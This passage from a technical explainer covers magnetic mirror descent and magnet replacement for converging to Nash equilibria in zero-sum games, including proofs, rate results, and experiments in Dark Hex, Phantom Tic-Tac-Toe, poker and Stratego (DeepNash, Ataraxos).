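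However, the magnet must lag behind the current policy. If it jumped to the current policy after every update, its pull would vanish and the update would be plain mirror descent with a smaller step size, which spirals outward.

### Why magnet replacement converges

A magnet that moves in jumps is easier to analyze. The learner holds the magnet still, solves the regularized game, makes the solution the next magnet and repeats. Pérolat and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and a later version of their method learned to play the board game Stratego. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, combined this idea with magnetic mirror descent. They point out that if the learner solves each regularized game exactly, the outer loop of magnet updates is the Bregman proximal-point method, a classical optimization scheme.

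Let π_n be the current magnet and π_{n+1} the exact regularized equilibrium for that magnet. The equilibrium condition from the fixed-magnet case becomes

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp( q_{n+1}(y)/α )

This looks like plain mirror descent with a step size of 1/α, except that q_{n+1} measures payoffs against the new policy, while mirror descent uses payoffs against the old one. That difference reverses the direction of the spiral. Taking logarithms gives

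α log( π_{n+1}(y)/π_n(y) ) = q_{n+1}(y) + c

where c is the same for every response. Now average both sides under π_{n+1}. A policy earns zero against itself, so c = α KL(π_{n+1}, π_n). Averaging under a Nash equilibrium π* instead gives

α [ KL(π*, π_n) − KL(π*, π_{n+1}) ] = Σ_y π*(y) q_{n+1}(y) + α KL(π_{n+1}, π_n)

The sum on the right is what π* earns against π_{n+1}. It cannot be negative, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses on average. Dropping it and dividing by α leaves

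KL(π*, π_{n+1}) ≤ KL(π*, π_n) − KL(π_{n+1}, π_n)

Each replacement brings the magnet closer to equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new magnet and the old. If π* gives every response positive probability, the dropped sum is zero and the relation is an equality.

Convergence follows when such a π* exists. Adding up the inequalities shows that the sum of the movements KL(π_{n+1}, π_n) cannot exceed the initial divergence KL(π*, π_0), so the movements shrink toward zero. KL(π*, π_n) also never rises above its starting value, which keeps every response's probability away from zero. Successive magnets therefore end up with nearly equal log-probabilities. By the formula from the fixed-magnet case, the exploitability of π_{n+1} is α times the gap between its largest and its average log-ratio to π_n, so it also goes to zero. Any point that the magnets approach repeatedly must then be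 an equilibrium. The inequality holds for that equilibrium too, so once the magnets come close to it, they cannot move away.

The argument works for every positive α, so the temperature never has to fall. Yu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequential games when a player's policy is a probability distribution over complete plans of play. Their theorem also covers other distance measures, but with KL divergence it assumes an equilibrium that gives every plan some probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because the second player sometimes bluffs with the Jack in equilibrium, and so the first player gives zero probability to any plan that checks a King and then folds it to a bet.

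### Magnet replacement in the three-response game

The next table continues the running example at α = 0.2, with an exact solution before each replacement.

| Replacements | A | B | C | KL from Nash equilibrium | Best responder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.059 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.239 | 0.389 | 0.037 | 52.7% |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.191 | 0.461 | 0.025 | 53.1% |
| 3 | 0.298 | 0.179 | 0.523 | 0.017 | 52.4% |
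| 4 | 0.251 | 0.191 | 0.559 | 0.012 | 51.2% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.563 | 0.008 | 52.4% |

The first row is the uniform magnet, and the second is the policy where training with a fixed magnet would stop. The divergence then falls by roughly a third with each replacement, as the magnet spirals toward (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The best responder's win rate sometimes rises when the magnet is replaced, from 52.7% to 53.1% at the second replacement and from 51.2% to 52.4% at the fifth. The first rise follows from the formula for exploitability, because C's log-ratio to the previous magnet grew from 0.155 to 0.169 while the average log-ratio dropped from 0.021 to 0.012. The inequality guarantees a lower divergence after each replacement, but lower exploitability only in the long run. Stopping after two replacements would give a policy that is closer to equilibrium than the first solution but slightly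 easier to beat.

### Choosing the temperature and the interval

Since any positive temperature works in theory, the choice is about speed. Close to an equilibrium that uses every response, the linear calculation from the fixed-magnet case also covers the outer loop. With s again measuring how fast the policy circulates (about 0.14 here), one replacement with an exact solution multiplies the divergence from the Nash equilibrium by 1/(1+s²/α²). One inner update at the best step size multiplies the divergence from the current regularized equilibrium by 1/(1+α²/s²). These two factors add up to one, so a temperature that speeds up one loop slows down the other:

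| Temperature α | Divergence left after one replacement | Divergence left after one inner update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 89% |

At α = 1, the learner solves each regularized game almost at once but needs about 35 magnet replacements to halve its distance from the Nash equilibrium. At α = 0.05, one replacement removes most of the distance, but solving each game takes many updates.

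Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural networks trained on sampled hands of Kuhn and Leduc poker. Final exploitability was high at very low temperatures, where noise disturbed training, and at very high ones. High temperatures mainly slowed their method, NashPG, but made magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet approach a point farther from the Nash equilibrium. A temperature of 0.2 worked well in both games, though the neural version has no convergence guarantee.

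Convergence also depends on how many updates the learner makes before replacing the magnet. In the linear calculation near the equilibrium, with α = 0.2 and η = 1.25, the divergence grows if the learner replaces the magnet after every one, two or three updates. Replacing it every four updates shrinks the divergence by less than 1% per replacement, every ten by 21%, and every twenty by about a third, as much as solving the regularized game exactly would. Ten updates give a slightly larger reduction per update than twenty, so there is little point in solving each game precisely.

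When the magnet is replaced every ten updates, the distance from the Nash equilibrium halves about every 29 updates. With a fixed magnet at α = 0.01, even the best step size needs about 140 updates to halve the distance from the regularized equilibrium, which differs slightly from the Nash equilibrium. The same calculation shows that the trailing magnet also spirals inward in this game. It is much slower at the settings Sokota and colleagues used, halving the divergence about every 1,300 updates, mainly because η = 0.1 is a small step for payoffs of this size.

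These figures are for one small game, near an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. They also assume exact payoffs, and noisy payoffs require much longer intervals.

### Approximate solutions and noisy payoffs

In practice, a learner stops each inner loop early, so its next magnet is slightly wrong and the errors may add up. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, prove that replacing the magnet still leads to a Nash equilibrium, and they give convergence rates. Their method runs mirror descent with a penalty for distance from an anchor policy, which serves as the magnet, and replaces the anchor with the current policy at a set interval.

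The rates apply when squared distance takes the place of KL divergence in both the penalty and the step. The proof bounds the duality gap of a new magnet by two quantities:

- the distance between the new magnet and the exact solution of the regularized game, which is the error from stopping early
- the distance between that exact solution and the old magnet, which is how far the magnet still has to move

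With exact payoffs, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the length of the interval, so an interval proportional to ln T is long enough for a run of T updates. The remaining movement shrinks as one over the square root of the number of replacements. We would expect this rate because the inequality above bounds the sum of the squared movements when the measure is squared distance. The duality gap of the last iterate is therefore at most of order ln T/√T.

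The noisy case assumes that the errors in the payoffs average to zero and have limited variance. The noise has to average out before each replacement of the magnet, so the interval between replacements grows to order T^{4/5}. The step size shrinks within each interval and resets when the next one begins. The expected gap shrinks very slowly, at order ln T/T^{1/10}. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of a million updates would replace the magnet about 16 times, and halving the guaranteed gap would take about 1,000 times as many updates.

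In experiments the method did better than this bound might suggest. Abe and colleagues tested it on three-player games in which each player plays a separate zero-sum game against each of the others, with 100 random instances of each type. The method beat plain and optimistic multiplicative weights both with exact payoffs and with added noise. With exact payoffs, it converged fastest using squared distance.

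*Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) improved both rates by moving the anchor more gradually. After k − 1 replacements, the policy is pulled toward a mixture with weight k/(k+1) on the latest anchor and 1/(k+1) on the first. With exact payoffs, the gap falls to order 1/T, ignoring logarithms, and the interval is again proportional to ln T. With noise, the gap is of order ln T/T^{1/7} and the interval is of order T^{6/7}. Halving the guaranteed gap under noise takes about 128 times as many updates, which is better but still far from practical.

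The 2023 paper proves less for KL divergence. The inner loop converges exponentially to the regularized equilibrium, as it does for magnetic mirror descent. If each magnet is the exact solution of the previous regularized game, the magnets converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if no equilibrium uses every action. The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not cover an inner loop that stops early.

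*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces mirror descent in the inner loop with CFR+. Its regularized games also force each player to give every action a minimum probability, which the learner halves each time the magnet moves. The paper proves that the last iterate of CFR+ converges to the solution of each regularized game for any step size, so the step size doesn't need retuning when the magnet moves. In nine versions of five standard games, the method clearly outperformed earlier algorithms with last-iterate guarantees.

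In tests by Meng and colleagues, the method never converged when they cleared the accumulated regrets at every replacement. Their proof of convergence to the Nash equilibrium relies on exact inner solutions, and they leave approximate ones to other work. Later papers, including *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025), note that the approach lacks a precise convergence rate.

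### What the existing proofs cover

Recent papers disagree about whether magnetic mirror descent has a proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý write in *NashDreamer* that magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium. They contrast it with the method of Pérolat and colleagues, which periodically replaces its reference policy and provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) discusses the two methods together. It treats convergence to a Nash equilibrium as established if the magnet is updated periodically or the regularization is annealed, and credits Pérolat and colleagues with the result.

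Part of the disagreement comes from treating similar algorithms as different. Abe and colleagues call their rule essentially different from magnetic mirror descent because it uses the slope of the penalty at the current policy, while magnetic mirror descent includes the whole penalty in the maximization. But Sokota and colleagues had shown that magnetic mirror descent is the same as mirror descent on a modified payoff with step size η/(1+ηα). When the penalty and the step use the same distance measure, this update is exactly the inner loop of Abe and colleagues' algorithm. Every constant step size that Abe and colleagues' theorem allows corresponds to some step size η for magnetic mirror descent. Their 2023 rates therefore apply to magnetic mirror descent with a replaced magnet if the distance measure is squared distance.

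| Setting | What is proved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced magnet, exact inner solutions, KL divergence | Convergence to a Nash equilibrium, no rate | Abe and colleagues, 2023 |
| The same, if some equilibrium uses every action | Divergence also falls at every replacement | Yu and colleagues |
| Replaced magnet, early stopping, squared distance, exact payoffs | Gap of order ln T/√T | Abe and colleagues, 2023 |
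| The same with noisy payoffs | Gap of order ln T/T^{1/10} | Abe and colleagues, 2023 |
| Trailing magnet | Nothing | Sokota and colleagues |
| Annealing as tested in the four sequential games | Nothing | Sokota and colleagues |

Some methods related to annealing have convergence proofs. Abe and colleagues cite older work that shrinks a penalty under fairly complicated conditions and proves that the policy eventually converges, but gives no rate. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate for an algorithm that builds on entropy regularization. Each player sees only the reward of its own sampled action, and in one-shot games the last iterate converges at a rate of t^{−1/8}.

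Much faster rates may be impossible with so little information. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a lower bound of order t^{−1/4} for one-shot games where players learn independently from their own rewards. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Faster rates are possible when each player also sees the opponent's action, which is easy to arrange in self-play because one program controls both sides.

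The behavioral form has the weakest support because its convergence is unproved even for a fixed magnet. Only experiments support the trailing magnet and the annealing schedules used in the poker tests. Magnetic Preference Optimization, the fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem because each player in a preference game moves only once. But it replaces its magnet under KL divergence and has to stop each inner loop early, and none of the proofs in the table gives a convergence rate for that combination.

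## Neural-network self-play in Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe

In the poker experiments, a program could store the action probabilities for every decision point in a table. Leduc poker has only 936 decision points. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, count about 27 million in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex and 6 million in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. For these larger games, a neural network has to supply the probabilities, and it trains on sampled games that never reach most of the decision points.

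In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with stones. Dark Hex hides each player's stones from the other, and in the abrupt version a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe hides the marks in the same way, but a player who picks an occupied square gets to pick again.

### The update as a change to PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It plays a batch of games with the current policy, then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that did better than expected become more likely. Sokota and colleagues write magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet as a variant of PPO that maximizes the average over sampled moves of

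[ π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ] Â(s, a) + α H(π(s)) − β KL( π(s), π_old(s) )

Here s is a decision point, a is the action taken there, π_old is the policy that played the batch, and H is the entropy. The advantage Â(s, a) estimates how much better a is than the policy's average result at s. Training code usually minimizes the negative of this expression as its loss.

The three terms correspond to those of the original update. The actions come from π_old, so averaging the first term over them gives

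Σ_a π_old(a|s) [ π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ] Â(s, a) = Σ_a π(a|s) Â(s, a)

This is the expected payoff of the new policy, minus a constant. The entropy bonus, with temperature α, pulls the new policy toward the uniform magnet. The last term, with weight β = 1/η, keeps the new policy near the old one.

Maximizing this expression separately at every decision point, with exact advantages, would give the closed-form update. A network can't do this because it uses the same weights at every decision point, so improving the policy at one changes it at others. PPO also takes only a few passes over each batch. The convergence theorem for a fixed magnet therefore does not apply to the neural version.

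Ordinary PPO already has most of these parts. One early variant has a KL penalty with the arguments in the opposite order, KL(π_old, π). The more popular variant clips the probability ratio, so that once an action's probability has changed by, say, 10%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. For small updates the two orders of the KL divergence are nearly equal, and Sokota and colleagues cite earlier tests on simulated robots in which both orders performed similarly.

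### The 2022 experiment

Sokota and colleagues started from the PPO code in RLlib, a reinforcement-learning library, and replaced its KL penalty with the reversed one. They lowered the temperature and the step size together:

α_t = η_t = 0.05 √(10,000,000 / t)

where t counts time steps. Both constants reached 0.05 at the end of training, after 10 million steps. The comparison included unmodified PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains one network to beat the average of its past policies and another to imitate that average.

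They estimated exploitability by training a deep Q-network (DQN) against each finished agent. A DQN learns the value of each action and plays the one with the highest value. Each DQN trained for 10 million steps and then played 2,000 games against the agent, moving first in half of them. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

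| Agent | Dark Hex, 1 million steps | Dark Hex, 10 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 1 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NFSP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Uniformly random play | – | 0.74 | – | 0.78 |
| First legal move every time | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Dark Hex has no ties, so 0.20 means the trained opponent won 60% of its games against magnetic mirror descent. The opponent won every game against PPO, which was therefore easier to beat than random play. After 1 million steps, every run of magnetic mirror descent was already less exploitable than any run of the other two methods at either checkpoint. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, since a better opponent might find weaknesses that the DQN missed.

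Testing only against fixed opponents could have hidden PPO's weakness. In Dark Hex, PPO beat a bot that always plays the first legal move by 0.92 points per game, while magnetic mirror descent beat the same bot by 0.66. When the two algorithms played each other, magnetic mirror descent won by 0.13 points per game in Dark Hex and 0.30 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

Sokota and colleagues give two reasons for caution in comparing the results. NFSP and PPO ran with their libraries' default settings, and RLlib's defaults for PPO are probably better than the NFSP settings, which came from an example for Leduc poker. But NFSP had an easier game than magnetic mirror descent and PPO because only NFSP knew which moves were legal. If either of these RLlib agents chose an illegal move, it received a small penalty and the program played a random legal move for it.

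A larger problem with the PPO comparison is that the researchers tuned magnetic mirror descent's temperature and step size but did not tune PPO's settings. Rudolph and colleagues list RLlib's default entropy coefficient as zero, so PPO apparently had no regularization toward a uniform policy. The 2022 experiment changed both the form of the KL penalty and the amount of entropy regularization, so its results don't show which change mattered.

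### Exact exploitability in five games

Rudolph and colleagues, including Sokota, tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO would do just as well with proper tuning. These methods adjust a policy directly by following the gradient of its expected payoff. The team suspected that earlier researchers had not tuned PPO carefully because those researchers expected it to fail in games with hidden information. Magnetic mirror descent also worked best with far more entropy than is usual in single-player problems, so a conventional search for settings could have missed the right range.

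The five games in the study were the abrupt and classical versions of 3x3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, plus Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Software written for the study computes exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for most of them, which removed the need for a trained opponent. It uses the sequence form, which is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree, and generates payoffs as needed instead of storing them.

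Seven algorithms played each game. For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs during tuning would not inflate the final results. In total, they did 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each lasting 10 million steps and using a network of the same size.

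| Method | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG (a relative of PPO) | Policy gradients with an entropy bonus | Lowest exploitability overall, roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Pull toward a policy that is replaced during training | Close in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Best responses to the average past policy | Close in some games, usually worse |
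| PSRO | Best responses to a mixture of earlier best responses | Poor, apart from some runs in classical Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Neural version of counterfactual regret minimization | Poor in every game |

Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. Classical Dark Hex is unusual because the first player can always win with a deterministic strategy, which is not possible in the abrupt version. This probably explains why some PSRO runs succeeded in the classical game, since a method that handles mixed policies badly can still find an equilibrium there.

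To check the new code, Rudolph and colleagues repeated the 2022 measurement for magnetic mirror descent. They obtained approximate exploitabilities of 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, compared with the original 0.20 and 0.15. This confirms the earlier results for magnetic mirror descent, but it no longer has a large lead over PPO after tuning.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and the study includes only one algorithm from each competing family, though dozens of variants exist. The search may have missed better settings for the losing methods. In preliminary runs, every algorithm still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

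### Magnet or entropy

A uniform magnet is equivalent to an entropy bonus, so these experiments cannot separate their effects. Rudolph and colleagues implemented magnetic mirror descent by adding the reverse KL penalty to their PPO code. Both algorithms had an entropy bonus, with the same default strength and the same range of alternative strengths. Their similar results suggest that the extra penalty on large updates matters little when PPO already limits them by clipping. Because both algorithms had a magnet, the results do not suggest that PPO can do without one.

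The strength of the entropy regularization mattered much more. Averaged over the three policy-gradient methods and all five games, exploitability was lowest for entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven widely used libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Sokota and colleagues' 2022 schedule kept the temperature between 0.05 and 0.2 from step 625,000 to the end of training.

In the three-response game, a small entropy bonus can fail to stop the circling. At step size η = 5, where plain mirror descent spiraled outward, each update with α = 0.01 still increases a small divergence from the regularized equilibrium by about 36% on average. With α = 0.1, each update reduces it by about a third. The threshold between growth and decline is roughly α = 0.045. It depends on the payoffs and the step size, so its closeness to the best coefficients for neural networks is a coincidence.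 But in the larger games too, a pull that is too weak for a fixed step size can slow the outward spiral without reversing it.

The evidence that entropy is the main explanation is strong but not conclusive. PPO did better in the second study, but that study also used different code, tuned PPO's other settings, and told it which moves were legal. Rudolph and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient only by factors of up to eight around 0.05, so they never tested PPO with a coefficient of zero. The same coefficient also has a slightly different effect in each game, because their code rescales the advantages in every batch to a standard spread.

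Two later papers report related results. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in this four-player card game, PPO's policy became steadily less random without an entropy bonus. A bonus coefficient of 0.05 gave the best results, and larger coefficients did worse. In a two-player fighting game, *FootsiesGym* (2026) found that PPO did about equally well with a constant entropy bonus and with a large one that shrank during training.

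Testing whether the choice of magnet matters requires one that isn't uniform. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) adds to PPO a magnet network whose weights are a moving average of the policy network's weights. This is a neural version of the trailing magnet that Sokota and colleagues tried in small poker games, though theirs averaged log-probabilities rather than weights. The paper compares this method with PPO using a uniform magnet whose pull weakens over time, on either of two schedules. Results are averaged over 24 seeds.

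In ordinary Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the moving magnet reached lower exploitability than the uniform one. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal payoffs, the methods performed about equally. After Maidment and colleagues added a "forfeit" action that is always worse than any normal result, the moving magnet did better in Rock-Paper-Scissors too. A uniform magnet keeps pulling the policy toward forfeiting, but a magnet made from past policies gradually drops that action as the policy learns to avoid it.

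The difference grew when most courses of action were bad. In the hardest version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player had to cross a grid to the square for its chosen action before time ran out, or forfeit. PPO with the moving magnet converged within 2 million steps. With a uniform magnet and a pull that weakened linearly, PPO made no progress for about 7 million steps. Once the pull was weak enough for PPO to learn not to forfeit, it was too weak to keep the policy mixed, and the policy settled near a single action.

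This is good evidence that the choice of magnet matters, not only the amount of entropy, though the strength of the pull also differed: it stayed constant for the moving magnet and faded for the uniform one. The result may also explain why a uniform magnet is adequate in Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Those games offer at most nine moves at a time, many of them reasonable, whereas in language-model training almost every possible string of text is a bad response.

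Noise in the advantage estimates is a separate source of error that a better magnet or temperature doesn't remove. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates this with Matching Pennies. If the opponent plays heads and tails equally often, both of the player's actions are worth zero. But PPO's usual estimate is +1 or −1, depending on which side the opponent played, even if the network predicts the value of every position perfectly. Good policies in these games have to stay random, so this noise doesn't fade as training improves them. Fan and Farina averaged over the possible later actions instead of relying on the sampled ones, and cut exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines, including magnetic mirror descent.

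### Training inside a learned model of the game

All these experiments depend on being able to play millions of games with little compute. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý instead train a network to predict how a game unfolds, then train the players partly on games the network generates. The network receives both players' actions during training, because otherwise it could not separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. Each player still chooses actions using only its own information.

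Holeček and Lisý tested magnetic mirror descent and R-NaD, the method of Pérolat and colleagues, each with and without the learned model. They used the PPO form of magnetic mirror descent, with a fixed uniform magnet and α = 0.2. They ran ten seeds of each method and measured the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability that Rudolph and colleagues report.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, R-NaD with the learned model needed only about a quarter as many real interactions to match the final result of ordinary R-NaD. Magnetic mirror descent also improved faster with the model, but eventually reached about the same level as without it. In five-card Goofspiel, the model made little difference to magnetic mirror descent, which had mostly converged before the generated games began.

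In Leduc poker, the model made both learning rules perform worse with the default settings. The network had not learned the initial deal properly and blurred together different private cards. Adjusting the model's training recovered most of R-NaD's lost performance, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

Battleship on a 5×5 board and 13-card Goofspiel were too large for an exact calculation of the duality gap, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO opponents against each side and used the most successful one, which gives a lower bound. The table shows the results at the end of training.

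| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD did much better in Goofspiel, and magnetic mirror descent with the learned model did best in Battleship. The learned model improved the results of the stronger learning rule in each game but not the weaker one.

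The Goofspiel result could be due to keeping the magnet fixed. Over the last third of training, the gap for ordinary magnetic mirror descent barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.73, while R-NaD's fell from 0.45 to 0.36. A learner near its regularized equilibrium would level off like this. However, Holeček and Lisý did not tune magnetic mirror descent for each game or try other temperatures, so poor settings could also be the cause.

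## Stratego: replacing the regularizing policy at full scale

In 2022, DeepMind used Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. R-NaD repeatedly replaces its regularizing policy, which serves as the magnet, during training. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented a much stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which keeps the magnet fixed and lowers the temperature instead.

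### Hidden pieces and long games

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one player's pieces in Stratego, whereas an opponent in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 different hands. Sokota and colleagues explain that the most successful poker programs transform the game in a way that takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they cannot handle Stratego. A Stratego game can also last hundreds of moves, and it does not break into small subproblems as a poker hand does.

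A tabular solver would need a separate entry for every arrangement of the pieces before the first move. The number of arrangements also makes computing exact exploitability infeasible, even with the software Rudolph and colleagues wrote for Dark Hex.

### A penalty inside the reward

The theory behind R-NaD comes from Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They studied a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes plain mirror descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that in one-shot zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, players following these rules keep returning close to their starting strategies. Perolat and colleagues extended this result to sequential games with hidden information.

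To stop the cycling, they changed the reward. In a one-shot game where player i chooses a and opponent j chooses b, player i receives

r̃_i(a, b) = r_i(a, b) − α log( π_i(a)/ρ_i(a) ) + α log( π_j(b)/ρ_j(b) )

Here r_i is the ordinary payoff and ρ is the regularizing policy. The first logarithm lowers a player's reward for choosing an action that they use more often than ρ does. The second adds whatever the first subtracts from the opponent's reward. The logarithms cancel when the two players' rewards are added, so the game stays zero-sum.

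Suppose both players in the three-response game choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with a uniform ρ and α = 0.2. If the first player answers A and the second answers B, the ordinary payoffs are 0.4 and −0.4. Regularization subtracts each player's penalty from their own payoff and adds it to their opponent's. The first player's penalty is 0.2 log(0.5/0.333) = 0.081. The second player's is 0.2 log(0.2/0.333) = −0.102, which is negative because they choose B less often than ρ would, so it raises their reward and lowers the first player's. The rewards become 0.217 and −0.217.

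Perolat and colleagues prove that, with this reward, the players' total divergence from the regularized equilibrium obeys

d/dt Σ_i KL(π_α,i, π_t,i) ≤ −α Σ_i KL(π_α,i, π_t,i)

The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^{−αt}. As the step size η goes to zero, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent gives the same rate, because t/η updates multiply its bound by (1+ηα)^{−t/η}, which approaches e^{−αt}.

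### How this differs from magnetic mirror descent

According to *NashDreamer*, R-NaD regularizes the reward, while magnetic mirror descent regularizes the policy. The two are equivalent in a one-shot game with exact payoffs, because the opponent's average penalty is the same whichever action the player chooses and so cancels when the action probabilities are normalized. This leaves the modified payoff that turns plain mirror descent into magnetic mirror descent. When actions are sampled, the opponent's penalty varies from round to round and adds noise. Wang and colleagues later tried a reward-based variant with language models.

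In a longer game, the two methods can have different solutions. The behavioral form of magnetic mirror descent applies the pull separately at each decision point, and its action values include only the results of the game. In R-NaD, an action's value also includes every later penalty on either player, so a player can gain by steering toward positions where the opponent has to move far from ρ. In expectation, each penalty is weighted by the probability that play reaches that decision point, as in the bidilated regularizer.

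Crediting each player's charges to the opponent matters more as games get longer. Suppose the average charge is 0.05 per move and a win is worth 1. Over 200 moves, a player's charges total 10. If each player's charges were only subtracted from their own reward, both players would do better to end the game quickly, even by losing. When each also receives the other's charges, the two totals roughly cancel in self-play, so winning still matters.

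### Replacing the policy in stages

The modified reward shifts the equilibrium, as a fixed magnet does, so R-NaD replaces its magnet, the regularizing policy, in stages. In each stage, the learning dynamics run on the modified reward until they settle, and the resulting policy becomes the regularizing policy for the next stage. If every stage reaches its exact solution, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium by the proximal-point argument.

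DeepNash could only approximate this procedure. Its stages last a preset number of network updates, whether or not the policy has settled. An abrupt switch would also change every reward at once, while the value network was still predicting the old ones. DeepNash therefore blends the old and new penalties during the first half of each stage. After n of the stage's N updates, the charge is α times

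(1−w) log( π/ρ_old ) + w log( π/ρ_new ), where w = min(1, 2n/N)

This is the same as using a single regularizing policy proportional to ρ_old^{1−w} ρ_new^{w}, apart from a rescaling constant. This policy moves gradually from the old policy to the new one, much like the trailing magnet in the small poker games, then stays fixed for the second half of the stage.

### DeepNash's results

DeepNash learned entirely from self-play and used no search when choosing moves. DeepMind (2022) reported win rates above 97% against the best existing programs and an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. In the April 2022 evaluation there, DeepNash won 42 of the 50 counted games against people.

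These results probably overstate how well DeepNash would do against the best players. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had already left Gravon by then, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

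Wins against older programs are even weaker evidence of strength. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five such programs, and Sokota and colleagues regard the test only as a sanity check. DeepNash had similar scores against programs but did much worse than Ataraxos against top players.

DeepMind also said in its announcement that DeepNash's style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem supports this only when every stage is solved exactly, which a neural network trained on sampled games does not do. An equilibrium policy should at least break even on average against any opponent if the players alternate sides. DeepNash's losses in 2023 do not show whether it fell short of that, because 28 games against a mixture of players are too few to tell.

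### Ataraxos: a fixed magnet with a falling temperature

The first version of the Ataraxos paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, appeared in November 2025. The system trains one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. For arrangements, the magnet is uniform and is implemented as an entropy bonus. For moves, the magnet is a policy that selects a movable piece uniformly at random, then selects uniformly among that piece's legal moves.

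The Ataraxos magnet differs from a uniform policy over all legal moves. If a player has two movable pieces, a Scout with nine legal moves and another piece with one, the uniform policy would choose the Scout 90% of the time, while the magnet chooses it half the time.

The move network's objective is the PPO form of magnetic mirror descent, with clipping added and this magnet in place of the uniform one. The temperature falls according to

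α_k = 0.05 / k^{0.3}

where k is the training iteration. It drops to about 0.006 by iteration 1,000 and to about 0.002 by the end of training, after roughly 42,000 iterations. The coefficient for arrangements starts at 0.1 and falls at the same rate.

The 2022 paper on magnetic mirror descent lowered the temperature and the step size together. Ataraxos follows the same principle by lowering the move network's learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁶, while the penalty for moving away from the previous policy keeps a constant weight of 0.1. Updates therefore become smaller as the pull toward the regularizing policy weakens.

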